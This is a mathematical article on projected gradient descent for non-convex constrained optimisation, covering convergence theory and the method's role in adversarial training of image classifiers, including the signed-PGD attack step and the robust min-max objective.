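# Projected gradient descent on non-convex constrained problems and its use in adversarial training

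## The problem, the algorithm and its two uses

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for minimising a function over a restricted set of points. It repeatedly takes a step downhill, against the gradient (the vector of partial derivatives), and then moves to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the allowed set. Mathematicians introduced the method in the 1960s and tried it mainly on optimal control, the problem of steering a system so as to minimise a chosen quantity. Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have used a modified version to find small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training trains the network on the changed images so that it learns to classify them correctly.

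Most theorems about projected gradient descent concern its original version, applied to functions whose gradient changes gradually. Neural networks often lack that property, and adversarial training commonly uses a different step, so it takes some work to establish which theorems apply.

### Two senses of "non-convex"

In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{w \in C} f(w),$$

where $f$ takes a vector of $d$ numbers to a single number and has a continuous gradient, and $C$ is a closed set, meaning one that contains its own boundary. Yu (2021), in *Projected Gradient*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, states the problem at this level of generality and lets $f$ and $C$ each be convex or not.

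A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. A set is convex if the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A problem can therefore be non-convex because of its function, its set, or both. The loss of a neural network over a small cube of images is a non-convex function with many peaks, on a simple convex set. Least-squares fitting with every unknown restricted to +1 or −1 has a convex function on a non-convex set of isolated points. Adversarial training normally poses the cube problem, but it can combine both difficulties. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that measures of image similarity other than the standard norms often produce complicated non-convex sets.

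Most of the theory asks for one more property. A function is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v)\|_2 \le L\,\|u - v\|_2 .$$

The constant $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change, and so determines how far one can step while still relying on the gradient at the starting point.

### Projection

The projection of a point $w$ onto $C$ is the nearest point of $C$ in Euclidean distance:

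$$P_C(w) = \arg\min_{z \in C} \|z - w\|_2 .$$

Projection leaves a point already in $C$ where it is and moves any other point to the boundary. Every point has exactly one nearest point in $C$ if $C$ is convex, but some points have several if it is not. For example, 0 is equally close to both members of the set $\{-1, +1\}$. The standard convergence proofs for convex sets rest on the fact that, at the projected point, the direction to $w$ and the direction to any other point of $C$ make an angle of at least 90 degrees.

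Projection is itself a minimisation problem, and Yu warns that PGD is practical only where it is cheap. For three common sets there is a formula. For a box, where coordinate $i$ must lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$,

$$[P(w)]_i = \min\{u_i, \max\{l_i, w_i\}\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value, so the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point $x$ is a cube, and the box formula applies with $l_i = x_i - \varepsilon$ and $u_i = x_i + \varepsilon$:

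$$[P(w)]_i = \min\{x_i + \varepsilon, \max\{x_i - \varepsilon, w_i\}\}.$$

Programmers call this clipping. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the ordinary round ball, projection shortens the displacement from the centre until it fits:

$$P(w) = x + \min\left\{1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|w - x\|_2}\right\}(w - x) \quad (w \ne x).$$

In adversarial training, $x$ is an image, $\delta$ is the change made to it, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size of $\delta$ allowed in a chosen norm. The budget is supposed to be small enough that a person would give the original and changed images the same label. However, Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and found none.

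The changed image must also be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this costs nothing, because the two constraints merge into another box:

$$\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i) \le \delta_i \le \min(\varepsilon, 1 - x_i).$$

A pixel at 0.98 with a budget of 0.03 can take any value from 0.95 to 1, the top of the pixel range. Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the budget and to the pixel range, in either order, gives the exact projection onto the set of images that satisfy both limits.

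With an $\ell_2$ budget, the shortcut fails. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the proposed change to two pixels is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The first pixel is already at its maximum of 1, and the second is at 0.1. Rescaling to the ball gives (0.3, 0.4), and clipping then gives (0, 0.4). The true projection is (0, 0.5), so the shortcut leaves part of the budget unused. Clipping first gives the true projection here, but not in every case. If the first pixel is instead at 0.7, the true projection is (0.3, 0.4), while clipping and then rescaling gives roughly (0.18, 0.47). Liang and colleagues show that both orders always return an allowed point, and in their experience clipping first comes much closer to the true projection. AutoAttack, a widely used package for testing robustness, clips first.

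The error can be serious for an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the box* (2021) compared the exact projection with the shortcut of projecting onto the ball and then clipping. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the exact projection lay on the surface of the ball, while the shortcut's result lay far inside it. One exact method, from *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), handles the $\ell_1$ ball and the box jointly by using a Lagrange multiplier for the $\ell_1$ constraint. For a fixed multiplier, the problem splits into one small problem per pixel, and a numerical search finds the multiplier at which the total change fits the budget.

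### The algorithm, and why it aims at a stationary point

One iteration of PGD is

$$w_{t+1} = P_C\big(w_t - \eta_t \nabla f(w_t)\big),$$

with step size $\eta_t > 0$. For maximisation the minus sign becomes a plus.

Leaving the allowed set and projecting back lets PGD make progress where gradient steps confined to the set cannot, as a small example from Yu shows. The problem is to minimise $\tfrac12(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ over non-negative pairs that sum to 1, starting from (1, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), and every step against it breaks the sum constraint, so a method that only takes gradient steps within the set never moves. PGD steps to $(1-\eta, 0)$, and for $\eta$ up to 1 the projection then moves it to $(1-\eta/2, \eta/2)$. With a step size of 1, PGD reaches the minimum, (½, ½), in one iteration.

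PGD comes to rest at a stationary point, an allowed point from which no allowed direction improves the objective to first order. For a convex set the condition on such a point $w^*$ is

$$\langle \nabla f(w^*),\, w - w^* \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } w \in C,$$

and it holds exactly when a PGD step from $w^*$ leads back to $w^*$. Every minimum over a convex set satisfies the condition. If $f$ is convex too, every point that satisfies it is a global minimum.

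Without convexity of $f$ the second statement is false, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $f(w) = -w^2$ on the interval from −1 to 2. The stationary points are −1, 0 and 2, and only 2 is the global minimum, with value −4. If PGD starts slightly to the left of 0 with a small step size, it moves to −1, where the value is −1, and stays there. If it starts at exactly 0, which is the maximum, it does not move. A gradient describes the function near the current point, and without convexity this local information does not constrain the values far away, so the gradients along one path cannot rule out a lower value elsewhere. This is why the general theorems guarantee a stationary point but not a global optimum.

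### From optimal control to adversarial examples

Goldstein first published the method in a two-page note, *Convex programming in Hilbert space* (1964). Levitin and Polyak developed it independently in Moscow in *Constrained Minimization Methods* (1966), noting that Goldstein's paper had appeared while theirs was in press. Their main theorem assumes a bounded, closed, convex set, an $L$-smooth function $f$ and step sizes below a limit that depends on $L$. The first part of the theorem, which does not require $f$ to be convex, shows that the function value falls at each iteration and that the distance between successive points tends to zero. They also gave the clipping formula for boxes and distinguished their method from Rosen's earlier, similarly named "gradient projection" method.

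Ten years later, Bertsekas (1976), in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method*, gave a rule for choosing the step size when $L$ is unknown, as it usually is. The rule starts with a trial step size and shrinks it until the function decreases enough. For $L$-smooth functions on closed convex sets, he proved that every limit point of the resulting sequence is stationary, again without assuming $f$ is convex. He thought the method suited large problems with simple constraints, such as control problems with a thousand bounded variables, because it can move along the boundary of the set, while rival methods stop at each new constraint.

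The second use has a separate origin. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trace it to the discovery of adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. The attack replaces the loss with its linear approximation around the image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The allowed changes form an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a cube, so each $|\delta_i|$ can reach $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$.

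Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated this step at a smaller size and clipped the result each time. Their "basic iterative method" starts at the clean image and changes each pixel by one level out of 255 at a time. They chose the number of steps by rule of thumb, so that the change could reach the edge of the budget without too much computation; a budget of 8 levels gets 10 steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point, called the procedure PGD, and built a training method around it.

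### The robust training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote down what such training should achieve as one problem inside another, a form they trace back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics around 1940:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S(x)} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with true label $y$, and $S(x)$ for the set of changes to $x$ that the budget and the pixel range allow. The loss $J$ is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The expectation is over the data distribution, and in practice an average over the training set replaces it.

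The inner problem is to find the allowed change to one image that maximises the loss, with the weights fixed. The outer problem is to choose weights that minimise the loss at those worst changes. If this maximum loss is small enough for a given image, no allowed change to it can fool the network. This guarantee requires the true maximum, and a search that falls short of it underestimates the loss.

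The outer problem minimises a loss that is non-convex in the weights, and the inner problem maximises a function that is far from concave (maximisation needs concavity where minimisation needs convexity). Mądry and colleagues remark that one would expect the inner problem to be intractable, although they found their measurements encouraging. Only the inner problem uses projection, because the weights usually have no constraint.

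### Signed PGD and the training loop

The usual inner search for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is signed PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = P\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $P$ clips to the box of allowed images and $\alpha$ is the step size. The full training loop, for a search of $N$ steps, runs as follows.

1. Take a training image $x$ with its label $y$ (in practice, a batch of them).
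2. Draw each coordinate of $\delta$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and clip $x+\delta$ to the pixel range.
3. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at $x+\delta$.
4. Add $\alpha$ to $\delta$ wherever that gradient is positive, subtract $\alpha$ wherever it is negative, and clip.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been $N$ rounds.
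6. With $\delta$ now fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at $x+\delta$, and update the weights as in ordinary training.
7. Go on to the next image or batch.

Published versions of the algorithm differ slightly. For example, the listing in Wong and colleagues allows starting from zero instead of a random point, and it clips only to the perturbation budget, not to the pixel range.

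For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, they trained with 7 steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8 levels. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign can move up to $N\alpha$ in total, which is 14 levels on CIFAR-10. That is enough to reach the edge of the budget from the clean value, but not quite enough to cross the 16 levels from one edge to the other. They ran one search per image in each pass through the data, reasoning that the image would get a new random start in the next pass.

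Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each pass. The search computes $N$ more, so Wong and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly a factor of $N$.

### Two algorithms under one name

In optimisation, "PGD" means taking steps along the gradient itself. In machine learning, it usually means taking steps along the sign of the gradient, though Liang and colleagues discuss the same attacks and write the update with the plain gradient. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) reserve "projected gradient method" for the optimisation algorithm and "PGD" for the attack in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. Calling the plain-gradient version "PGD" and the other "signed PGD" makes the same distinction.

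Taking the signs of the gradient changes both the direction and the length of the step. Tao and colleagues observe that it amounts to dividing each coordinate of the gradient by its own absolute value. A gradient of (3, 0.01) becomes (1, 1), which points about 45 degrees away from the original. Plain steps shrink as the gradient shrinks, but a signed step moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the full $\alpha$ however flat the function has become, and this can prevent convergence even on convex functions. Mądry and colleagues' reason for taking signs is that it makes the step size easier to choose.

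Although both algorithms use the same projection, the old theorems do not necessarily hold when the direction changes. Levitin and Polyak's theorem for unconstrained problems covers a family of directions close enough to the gradient, but in 1966 they noted as "a curious point" that this freedom does not extend in the same way to constrained problems.

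## The convergence proof for smooth objectives and convex sets

Plain PGD is guaranteed to come within a tolerance τ of stationarity in a number of steps proportional to 1/τ² if the function is $L$-smooth and bounded below and the allowed set is closed and convex. The function need not be convex. The short proof uses each assumption at a specific line, so it is easy to see later what goes wrong when a neural network or a signed step violates one of them.

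### The gradient mapping

Without constraints, a small gradient marks a nearly stationary point. With constraints this test fails. The minimum of $f(w) = w$ on the interval from 1 to 2 is at 1, where the gradient is 1, and no point of the interval has a smaller one. The usual replacement is the gradient mapping, the move made by one PGD step divided by the step size:

$$G_\eta(w) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(w - P_C\big(w - \eta\nabla f(w)\big)\Big).$$

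With this notation, a PGD step is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, G_\eta(w_t)$, which has the same form as ordinary gradient descent. The gradient mapping equals the gradient if the gradient step stays inside the set, and it is zero if the boundary blocks the step completely.

A projected gradient step leaves a point $w^*$ unchanged exactly when $w^*$ is stationary, for any step size $\eta > 0$. Beck's *Lecture 9* proves this using only the angle property of projection onto a convex set $C$: $z^*$ is the projection of $u$ exactly when $\langle u - z^*, z - z^*\rangle \le 0$ for every $z$ in $C$. Substituting $u = w^* - \eta\nabla f(w^*)$ and $z^* = w^*$ gives $-\eta\langle\nabla f(w^*), z - w^*\rangle \le 0$, which is the definition of a stationary point.

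### The theorem, line by line

Let $f^*$ be a number that $f$ never goes below on $C$, fix a step size with $0 < \eta < 2/L$, and write $G_t$ for $G_\eta(w_t)$. The theorem states that after $K$ steps

$$\min_{0 \le t < K} \|G_t\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{f(w_0) - f^*}{K\,(\eta - L\eta^2/2)}.$$

The proof starts from the angle property. Take $u = w_t - \eta\nabla f(w_t)$, whose projection is $w_{t+1}$, and take $z = w_t$, which lies in $C$. Then $u - w_{t+1} = \eta(G_t - \nabla f(w_t))$ and $z - w_{t+1} = \eta G_t$. Substituting these and dividing by $\eta^2$ gives

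$$\langle \nabla f(w_t), G_t\rangle \ge \|G_t\|_2^2. \tag{1}$$

So the projected step still goes downhill, at a slope that its own length controls.

Next comes smoothness. Along the segment from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, the gradient at a fraction $s$ of the way differs from $\nabla f(w_t)$ by at most $Ls\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|_2$. Integrating over $s$ from 0 to 1 gives the standard upper bound

$$f(w_{t+1}) \le f(w_t) + \langle\nabla f(w_t), w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle + \frac{L}{2}\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|_2^2. \tag{2}$$

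Now replace $w_{t+1} - w_t$ by $-\eta G_t$ in (2) and apply (1) to the middle term:

$$f(w_{t+1}) \le f(w_t) - \Big(\eta - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big)\|G_t\|_2^2. \tag{3}$$

Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, prove (1) and (3) in this form and call $G$ the "projected gradient". The term $\eta$ in the bracket is the first-order gain, and $L\eta^2/2$ is the most that curvature can reduce it. The bracket is positive for any step size below $2/L$ and largest at $\eta = 1/L$, where it equals $1/(2L)$.

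The last line is a sum. Adding (3) over $t = 0, \dots, K-1$ cancels all the intermediate function values:

$$\Big(\eta - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\|G_t\|_2^2 \le f(w_0) - f(w_K) \le f(w_0) - f^*.$$

The smallest of $K$ numbers is at most their average, which proves the theorem. With $\eta = 1/L$ it reads

$$\min_{0\le t<K}\|G_t\|_2^2 \le \frac{2L\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{K},$$

so $K \ge 2L(f(w_0)-f^*)/\tau^2$ steps are enough to find a point with $\|G_t\|_2 \le \tau$. In other words, every step at which the gradient mapping exceeds τ lowers the function by more than $\tau^2/(2L)$, and the function has only $f(w_0)-f^*$ to lose. The dimension $d$ does not appear in the count, and neither does the size of the set, which may be unbounded.

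A small gradient mapping at $w_t$ is a statement about the step that PGD takes there. Chen (2024), in *Lecture 15*, a set of course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, turns it into a statement about the next point. If $\|G_t\|_2 \le \tau$, then for every $z$ in $C$

$$\langle -\nabla f(w_{t+1}),\, z - w_{t+1}\rangle \le (1+L\eta)\,\tau\,\|z-w_{t+1}\|_2. \tag{4}$$

With $\eta = 1/L$ the factor is 2, so no feasible direction at $w_{t+1}$ has a descent slope steeper than $2\tau$. Halving the tolerance on the gradient mapping lowers this bound to $\tau$ and raises the sufficient number of steps to $8L(f(w_0)-f^*)/\tau^2$.

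### Where the assumptions enter

Convexity of $f$ appears nowhere. Convexity of $C$ appears twice: in the angle property behind (1), and in (2), which needs the segment between two allowed points to stay in the region where $f$ is smooth. (Non-convex sets need a different argument.)

The direction of the step matters in (1). In unconstrained problems, a short enough step in any direction that makes an acute angle with $-\nabla f$ lowers the function. Chen warns that this may no longer hold after projection. Suppose the allowed set is the line $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and the gradient is (3, 1). The direction (−1, −2) points downhill, since its inner product with the gradient is −5. Its projection onto the line is (½, −½), whose inner product with the gradient is +1, so the projected step goes uphill. The plain gradient step avoids this problem because the same vector, $\nabla f(w_t)$, appears in both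 the projection and the smoothness bound.

The smoothness assumption matters even for finding a stationary point, which people often describe as the easy part of non-convex optimisation. Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, study cubic polynomials on the whole space. The gradient of a cubic grows quadratically, so in general no finite $L$ works everywhere. They construct cubics in $n$ variables, with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, whose exact critical point contains the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, where each number is the square of the previous one plus 1. Even an approximate critical point, with gradient norm up to $\sqrt{n}/4$, takes exponentially many digits to write down.

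They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably bring the gradient norm of a cubic below roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times its largest coefficient, even when the cubic has an exact critical point whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. They prove a similar result for degree-six polynomials that are bounded below. These results are consistent with the theorem. On a bounded box, a cubic has a finite $L$ and PGD finds an approximately stationary point, but that point may be on the boundary, where the gradient need not be small.

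Neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which have kinks, also fall outside the smoothness assumption.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Hazan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the gradient and the gradient mapping with a needle-in-a-haystack function on a cube in $n$ dimensions. The gradient is the same everywhere except in one small hidden valley, which contains the only point with zero gradient. Gradients outside the valley give no information about its location, so any algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in $n$ to find it.

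Finding a point with a small gradient is hopeless in this problem, but PGD easily reaches one with a small gradient mapping by descending the slope into a corner of the cube, where it stops. The corner is a stationary point of the constrained problem with or without the valley. The valley may contain a far lower value, but the theorem does not guarantee that PGD will find it.

A tolerance on the gradient mapping means little unless the step size η is also given. A PGD step between two points of $C$ cannot be longer than the set's diameter $D$, so $\|G_\eta(w)\|_2 \le D/\eta$ at every allowed point, and a huge step size makes the gradient mapping small everywhere. Hazan and colleagues' figure shows that as η decreases, the region with a small gradient mapping shrinks to the neighbourhoods of the valley and the corner.

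### The Frank-Wolfe gap

The adversarial training literature often uses a measure that has no step size in it. The Frank-Wolfe gap is the largest first-order improvement available anywhere in the allowed set:

$$g(w) = \max_{z\in C}\,\langle\nabla f(w),\, w - z\rangle.$$

The gap takes its name from the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves towards the maximising $z$ at each iteration and so needs no projection. Papers on adversarial training call the gap FOSC, short for first-order stationary condition. Like the gradient mapping, it is never negative on $C$ and is zero exactly at stationary points. However, the gradient mapping is a slope, while the gap is a slope times a distance and so has the units of the function. For $f(w) = -0.01w$ on the interval from 0 to 100, the gradient mapping at $w = 0$ has size 0.01 for any step size up to 10,000. This makes the point look nearly stationary, but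 the gap there is 1.

A bound on the gap follows from the same angle property as before. Let $w^+ = w - \eta G$ be the next PGD point after $w$. For any $z$ in $C$, the property gives $\langle \eta G - \eta\nabla f(w),\, z - w^+\rangle \le 0$, which rearranges to

$$\langle\nabla f(w), w^+ - z\rangle \le \langle G, w^+ - z\rangle \le D\,\|G\|_2.$$

The rest of the way, from $w^+$ back to $w$, contributes $\langle\nabla f(w), w - w^+\rangle = \eta\langle\nabla f(w), G\rangle \le \eta\|\nabla f(w)\|_2\|G\|_2$. Adding the two and taking the worst $z$,

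$$g(w) \le \big(D + \eta\,\|\nabla f(w)\|_2\big)\,\|G_\eta(w)\|_2.$$

In the other direction, choosing $z = w^+$ in the definition of the gap and applying (1) gives $g(w) \ge \eta\|G_\eta(w)\|_2^2$. So if either measure is small, the other is too, although with η = 1 a gap of 0.0001 only guarantees that the norm of the gradient mapping is at most 0.01.

On a bounded set, the theorem also implies that the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li, 2026) lists the same rate for the Frank-Wolfe method on non-convex functions. It also notes that standard guarantees for Frank-Wolfe involve the diameter of the set, unlike those for PGD.

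For the inner problem of adversarial training the gap has a closed form. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$ at the current image $x+\delta$. The search is a maximisation, so the gap is the largest value of $\sum_i g_i(\delta'_i - \delta_i)$ over all changes $\delta'$ within the budget. On an $\ell_\infty$ ball the best choice is the fast gradient sign step, $\delta'_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and so

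$$\text{gap} = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i g_i\delta_i = \sum_i\big(\varepsilon|g_i| - g_i\delta_i\big).$$

Every term in the last sum is at least zero, and a term is zero when the pixel has no first-order effect on the loss or already sits at the edge of the budget on the side that raises the loss. At the clean image, where δ = 0, the gap is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, exactly the increase in loss that the linear approximation gives for that step. If the pixel range shrinks the ball to a smaller box, with pixel $i$ of the changed image between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the term becomes the larger of $g_i(u_i - x_i - \delta_i)$ and $g_i(l_i - x_i - \delta_i)$. Computing the gap takes one gradient and no projection, so it is practical to check at every step of the search during training.

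### An example on a square

Consider $f(x, y) = -x^2/2 + y^2/2$ on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The gradient is $(-x, y)$, so $L = 1$. The minimum value is −0.5, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The origin is a saddle point, a minimum in the $y$ direction and a maximum in the $x$ direction. With η = 0.5, each PGD step multiplies $x$ by 1.5, halves $y$, and clips the result to the square. The first steps from (0.2, 0.8) are as follows.

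| Step | Point | $f$ | $\|G\|_2$ | Frank-Wolfe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.300 | 0.825 | 1.600 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.035 | 0.500 | 0.770 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.2) | −0.081 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| 3 | (0.675, 0.1) | −0.223 | 0.658 | 0.329 |
| 4 | (1, 0.05) | −0.499 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

At the fourth step $x$ would reach 1.0125, but clipping sets it to 1. From then on $x$ stays at 1 while $y$ keeps halving, so the points tend to (1, 0). The gradient there is nonzero, (−1, 0), but the descent direction points straight out of the square, so the gradient mapping is zero. At step 4, the previous subsection's bound on the gap is (2.83 + 0.50) × 0.05, or about 0.17, while the true gap is 0.053.

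The theorem's bound is very loose for this problem. Here $f(w_0) - f^* = 0.8$ and $\eta - L\eta^2/2 = 0.375$, so it guarantees a gradient mapping of 0.05 only after 854 steps, while PGD reaches that value in four. The bound has to hold for every function with the same $L and the same initial gap $f(w_0) - f^*$, and this function is unusually easy for PGD.

If PGD starts on the line $x = 0$, it stays there, because multiplying zero by 1.5 gives zero. From (0, 0.8), for example, it moves straight down the line and converges to the saddle at the origin, where $f = 0$. The theorem still holds, because a saddle is a stationary point. The starts that lead to the saddle in this example form a line, which has zero area. This example doesn't settle whether a positive share of starts can converge to a saddle on other constrained problems.

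### Best point, last point and the whole sequence

The theorem bounds the smallest gradient mapping along the path but does not bound the most recent one. For convex functions the two are the same size because, as Chen notes, the gradient mapping never grows from one step to the next. In the table, however, it grows from 0.492 to 0.658 as PGD takes longer steps toward the boundary.

The effect is much larger when the start is close to the bad line. From (0.001, 0.8), the gradient mapping falls to 0.017 at step 6, when the point is at about (0.011, 0.013). The mapping then rises to about 0.66 at step 16, and $x$ reaches the edge at step 18. A program that stops when the gradient mapping drops below 0.02 halts next to the saddle with a function value of about zero, though another dozen steps would have lowered the value to nearly −0.5.

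The best point by this measure can therefore have a poor function value. With true gradient steps of size below $2/L$, inequality (3) makes the function value fall at every step. The last point then has the lowest value found, so it is the natural one to keep when searching for the highest loss.

The squared norms of the gradient mappings have a finite sum, so the gradient mappings tend to zero and every limit point of the iterates is stationary, as Bertsekas found for his step-size rule. But the iterates may have many limit points. Some infinitely differentiable functions have a valley that spirals in towards a circle, so the path of steepest descent circles forever without converging to a point.

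The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition rules out such spirals. Let $r(w)$ be the steepest downhill slope available at $w$ among allowed directions, or zero if there is none. In its most common form, the condition says that near a limit point with value $\bar f$, the slope cannot be too small while the function is still above that value:

$$r(w) \ge c\,\big(f(w) - \bar f\big)^{q} \quad\text{for some } c > 0 \text{ and } 0 \le q < 1.$$

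Polynomials on boxes and balls satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, as do real-analytic functions. Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter proved in 2013 that, under this condition, each bounded sequence generated by a family of descent methods that includes PGD converges to a single point.

The argument for PGD combines three facts. Let $m_t$ be the length of step $t$, and let $s_t = f(w_t) - \bar f$. By (3), $s_t - s_{t+1}$ is at least a constant times $m_t^2$. By (4), $r(w_t)$ is at most a constant times $m_{t-1}$, so the condition makes $s_t^{\,q}$ at most a constant times $m_{t-1}$ as well. Finally, $s^{1-q}$ is a concave function of $s$, so its fall from one step to the next is at least $(1-q)\,s_t^{-q}(s_t - s_{t+1})$. Putting these together gives, for some constant $M$,

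$$m_t^2 \le M\, m_{t-1}\big(s_t^{\,1-q} - s_{t+1}^{\,1-q}\big), \quad\text{hence}\quad m_t \le \tfrac12 m_{t-1} + \tfrac{M}{2}\big(s_t^{\,1-q} - s_{t+1}^{\,1-q}\big).$$

The second inequality holds because the square root of a product is at most the average of its factors. When we sum over all later steps, the bracketed terms cancel and leave a finite number, so the path has finite total length and must converge. The bound on the length also keeps the path near the limit point, where the condition applies.

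In the square example, along the edge $x = 1$, the slope is $|y|$ and the height above the minimum is $y^2/2$. The condition therefore holds with $q = ½$, which gives geometric convergence, and $y$ halves at every step. However, the condition does not distinguish between types of stationary point. It also holds at the saddle at the origin, and PGD from (0, 0.8) converges there just as fast.

### Choosing the step size without knowing L

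When $L$ is unknown, Bertsekas's step-size rule can take the place of 1/L, and the descent inequality shows what this costs. In the version Beck gives, the search starts from a trial size $s$ and multiplies it by a factor β below 1 until

$$f(w_t) - f(w_{t+1}) \ge c\,\eta\,\|G_\eta(w_t)\|_2^2,$$

for a chosen fraction $c$ between 0 and 1. By (3), every step size up to $2(1-c)/L$ passes, so the search ends with η at least as large as the smaller of $s$ and $2\beta(1-c)/L$. With $c = \beta = ½$ and a large enough $s$, each step lowers the function by at least $\|G_\eta(w_t)\|_2^2/(4L)$, half of what the best fixed step guarantees. Ignorance of $L$ therefore at most doubles the guaranteed number of steps, but every rejected trial costs an extra projection and function evaluation.

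Lan, Li and Xu (2024), in *Projected gradient methods for nonconvex and stochastic smooth optimization*, avoid the trials. After each step their method computes the curvature it has just met,

$$L_t = \frac{2\big(f(w_t) - f(w_{t-1}) - \langle\nabla f(w_{t-1}), w_t - w_{t-1}\rangle\big)}{\|w_t - w_{t-1}\|_2^2},$$

and uses 1 divided by the largest such estimate so far as the next step size. If the estimate is too low the function can go up. But a rise happens only when the new curvature is more than double the old maximum, and since the estimates never exceed $L$, this can happen only about $\log_2(L/L_0)$ times, where $L_0$ is the first guess. They prove that the method needs the same order of steps as PGD with a known $L$, plus a logarithmic term.

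Their analysis also measures how much non-convexity costs. Let $l$ be the lower curvature, the smallest number such that $f$ never dips more than $\tfrac{l}{2}\|u-v\|_2^2$ below its tangent plane at $v$. Convex functions have $l = 0$, and $l$ is never more than $L$. On a bounded set of diameter $D$, PGD with step size 1/L needs on the order of

$$\frac{LD}{\tau} + \frac{L\,l\,D^2}{\tau^2}$$

steps. The 1/τ² term disappears for a convex function, and it stays small when the function bends down only slightly. Least-squares fitting with a mildly non-convex penalty is such a case, because the squared-error part can make $L$ large without adding anything to $l$.

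### Lower bounds on the number of steps

Whether any method can beat 1/τ² on general smooth functions depends on the dimension. In *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) prove that in high dimension no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor, even if the algorithm is randomised or uses derivatives of all orders. Their bound counts queries, each of which returns the function's value and derivatives at one point.

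The proof uses a function of $T$ coordinates. At the starting point, only the first coordinate appears in the derivatives, and each later one appears only after the one before it has moved. The gradient norm stays above τ until the last coordinate has moved, so an algorithm that moves only along coordinates that have already appeared in the derivatives needs at least $T$ queries.

To keep a deterministic algorithm from finding the hidden coordinates by guessing, Carmon and colleagues rotate the function so that its hidden directions are perpendicular to every point the algorithm has queried. For a randomised algorithm, a random rotation in a space of much higher dimension is enough. Each link of the chain accounts for a decrease in function value on the order of $\tau^2/L$, so a total decrease of $f(w_0)-f^*$ allows a chain of length on the order of $L(f(w_0)-f^*)/\tau^2$. The upper bound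 uses the same order of decrease per step, and the two bounds match up to a constant.

The whole space is a closed convex set, so without further assumptions no method can improve on the theorem's order for all closed convex sets. Faster rates are possible when the second derivatives are also Lipschitz. The companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017), shows that the lower bound for deterministic gradient methods then drops to $\tau^{-12/7}$, and known methods come close, at about $\tau^{-7/4}$.

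The chain needs a dimension that grows at least as fast as 1/τ², so its lower bound does not apply in a fixed low dimension. Stephen Vavasis proved in 1993 that finding a τ-stationary point on a square takes at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ queries. This is far below 1/τ², and for thirty years nobody knew whether it was tight. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) proved that it is by giving an algorithm that matches it. The paper also shows that the correct order on the unbounded plane is 1/τ.

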